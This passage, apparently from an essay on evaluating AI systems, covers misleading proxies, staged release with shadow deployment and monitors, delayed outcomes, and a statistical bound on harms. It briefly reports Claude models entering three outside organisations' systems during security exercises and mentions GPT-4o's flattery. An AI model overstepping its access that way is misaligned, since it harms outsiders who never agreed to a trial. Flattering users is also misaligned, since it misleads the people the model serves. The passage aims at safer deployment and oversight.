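Recent figures on programming show a similar drop from the proxy to what people presumably want. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. A company that judged its AI tools by how much code its programmers wrote could have concluded that the tools had made them almost three times as productive.

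How much of such an increase can be attributed to AI depends on the comparison group. If programmers choose when to take up an AI tool, some will do so because they are starting a large project, and they would have written more code that month anyway. Comparing each programmer with her own earlier work accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for the timing of large projects.

The downloads are even harder to interpret. The extra releases may be worse than the old ones, or nobody may need them, or users may not have found them yet. People also have limited time to try new software, so if every programmer releases 30% more, downloads might rise by less than that even if the quality is unchanged. Downloads are also a proxy, since a tool that a firm's own accountants use every day may never appear in any public count.

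### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can plan a system's release so that she learns about its outcomes along the way. Krentsel and colleagues propose doing this with the assurance-revision loop, which they assemble mostly from established engineering practice. The loop limits how many people a new program can affect until there is evidence that the program works. The developer first runs the program on recorded cases. Next, in shadow deployment, the program receives live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. The developer then releases it to a small group of users and gradually to everyone, with a tested way to go back to the old version.

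The hospital could run its cost-based program in shadow deployment for a month and ask a nurse to visit some of the patients it ranked high and some it ranked low. If the nurse had no objection to the rankings, the hospital could use the program at a few randomly chosen clinics and compare emergency admissions there with admissions at the others. The nurse might notice patient 1, who has many illnesses and low bills, within days. Comparing admissions would take longer, but it could also show that patients with places in the care programme were benefiting little from it.

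While the program runs, monitors check whether it meets its requirements and whether the assumptions behind it hold. For the key-value store, a monitor would compare the values that the store returns with the values that clients wrote. Krentsel and colleagues would have agents write many of these monitors, but they warn that a monitor based on the same requirements as the program may omit the same things. People therefore have to review the monitors and add measurements from other sources. They also have to agree beforehand what an alarm will trigger, such as halting the release.

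When something looks wrong, someone with authority decides whether the behaviour is acceptable. If it isn't, the team saves the evidence needed to reproduce it and works out what to repair. The hospital examples in this table are invented.

| What was wrong | What to repair | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The program violates a stated requirement | The program, and the test that missed the fault | It misreads bills from one insurer |
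| The requirements allow something the principal rejects | The requirements, and the test | It gives places to costly patients instead of ill ones |
| Conditions in use differ from those assumed | The assumptions, test cases or monitors | A new clinic's patients are much older |

The team then rebuilds and retests the program and repeats the gradual release. Krentsel and colleagues are writing about ordinary code. For a learned system, rebuilding would usually mean retraining on the corrected labels or reward, as OpenAI might have done with GPT-4o if a smaller release had revealed the flattery first. Diagnosis matters because retraining on more of the same bills would be a reasonable response to the fault in the table's first row but wouldn't help with the one in the second.

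Krentsel and colleagues argue for the loop but report no experiment that tests it as a whole. They expect human judgement to become the scarce resource, since agents can write programs much faster than people can decide whether they want the results. Automation may also make that judgement worse, because people who see only the rare, difficult cases lose the routine practice that would help them handle them.

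### Outcomes that arrive late or mislead

An eighth-grader takes more than four years to finish high school, so Wisconsin had to train its 2020–21 model for eighth grade on pupils who had been in that grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. The state trained new models every year, so by the time anyone could find out whether one year's warnings had helped, the state had replaced the model several times.

Researchers who can't wait for the outcome may measure something that changes sooner. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools with roughly 38,000 pupils. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with a system, but the researchers found no effect on other measured results, such as suspensions and low marks. Absence is a proxy for graduation, so researchers would still have to check whether reducing it this way keeps pupils in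 school until they graduate.

Outcomes can also mislead because of who receives the treatment. If the hospital's programme takes the sickest patients, they may well have more emergencies than the patients it turned away, even if the programme prevents many. Random assignment solves this, but a hospital may be unwilling to let chance deny a very ill patient a place. It could more easily defend a lottery among patients with similar needs when there aren't enough places for all of them.

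Somebody also has to choose the outcome, and that choice needs checking too. A state can raise its graduation rate, for example, by teaching pupils better or by making the exams easier. Hardly anyone would dispute that deaths were the right outcome to count in the arrhythmia trial, but even that choice suited particular patients. The trial excluded patients whose arrhythmias made them faint, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Such a patient might reasonably care about relief from the fainting as well as how long he will live.

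### Harms that a staged trial can bound

Suppose a system seriously harms each user with probability $p$, independently of the others. If a trial with $n$ users harms nobody, the largest $p$ that the result leaves plausible at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 users without harm, the risk could still be 1 in 1,000. Releasing the system to 10 million people at once might harm 10,000 of them. If the developer instead expands to 30,000 users, she should expect at most about 30 cases, and she can stop when they begin to appear. That limit of about 30 holds at every later stage, as long as she multiplies the number of users by no more than ten after each stage without harm.

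This can work even when the harm to each person is permanent. By the final count in the arrhythmia trial, 37 more patients had died on the two drugs than on placebo. Stopping the trial early kept that number from growing, and the result gave doctors a reason to stop prescribing the drugs to other similar patients.

The calculation assumes that the harm falls on users in the trial, that it appears before the next stage begins, and that it grows only in proportion to the number of users. Any of these can fail:

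- The harm may fall on outsiders. The three organisations whose systems Claude models entered during security exercises had not joined a trial. It happened in three of 141,006 runs, so a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one. A single such run could also do any amount of damage.
- The harm may appear after the trial. A tutoring program could raise children's marks this year and leave them unable to study alone when they reach university.
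- The harm may exist only at full scale. If ten members of a large gym have agents that cancel other people's reservations, the ten get their classes and a few strangers complain. If every member has one, no reservation is worth anything.

For harms like these, a developer has to limit what the system can do as well as how many people use it. Krentsel and colleagues recommend isolating agents from networks and credentials they don't need. They would restrict an agent to reversible actions when nobody is available to settle an open question, and require explicit approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

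Someone still has to know which actions are reversible. For example, cancelling a person's gym reservation is irreversible if the agent's user then takes the last place, even though it looks reversible because anyone can book again.
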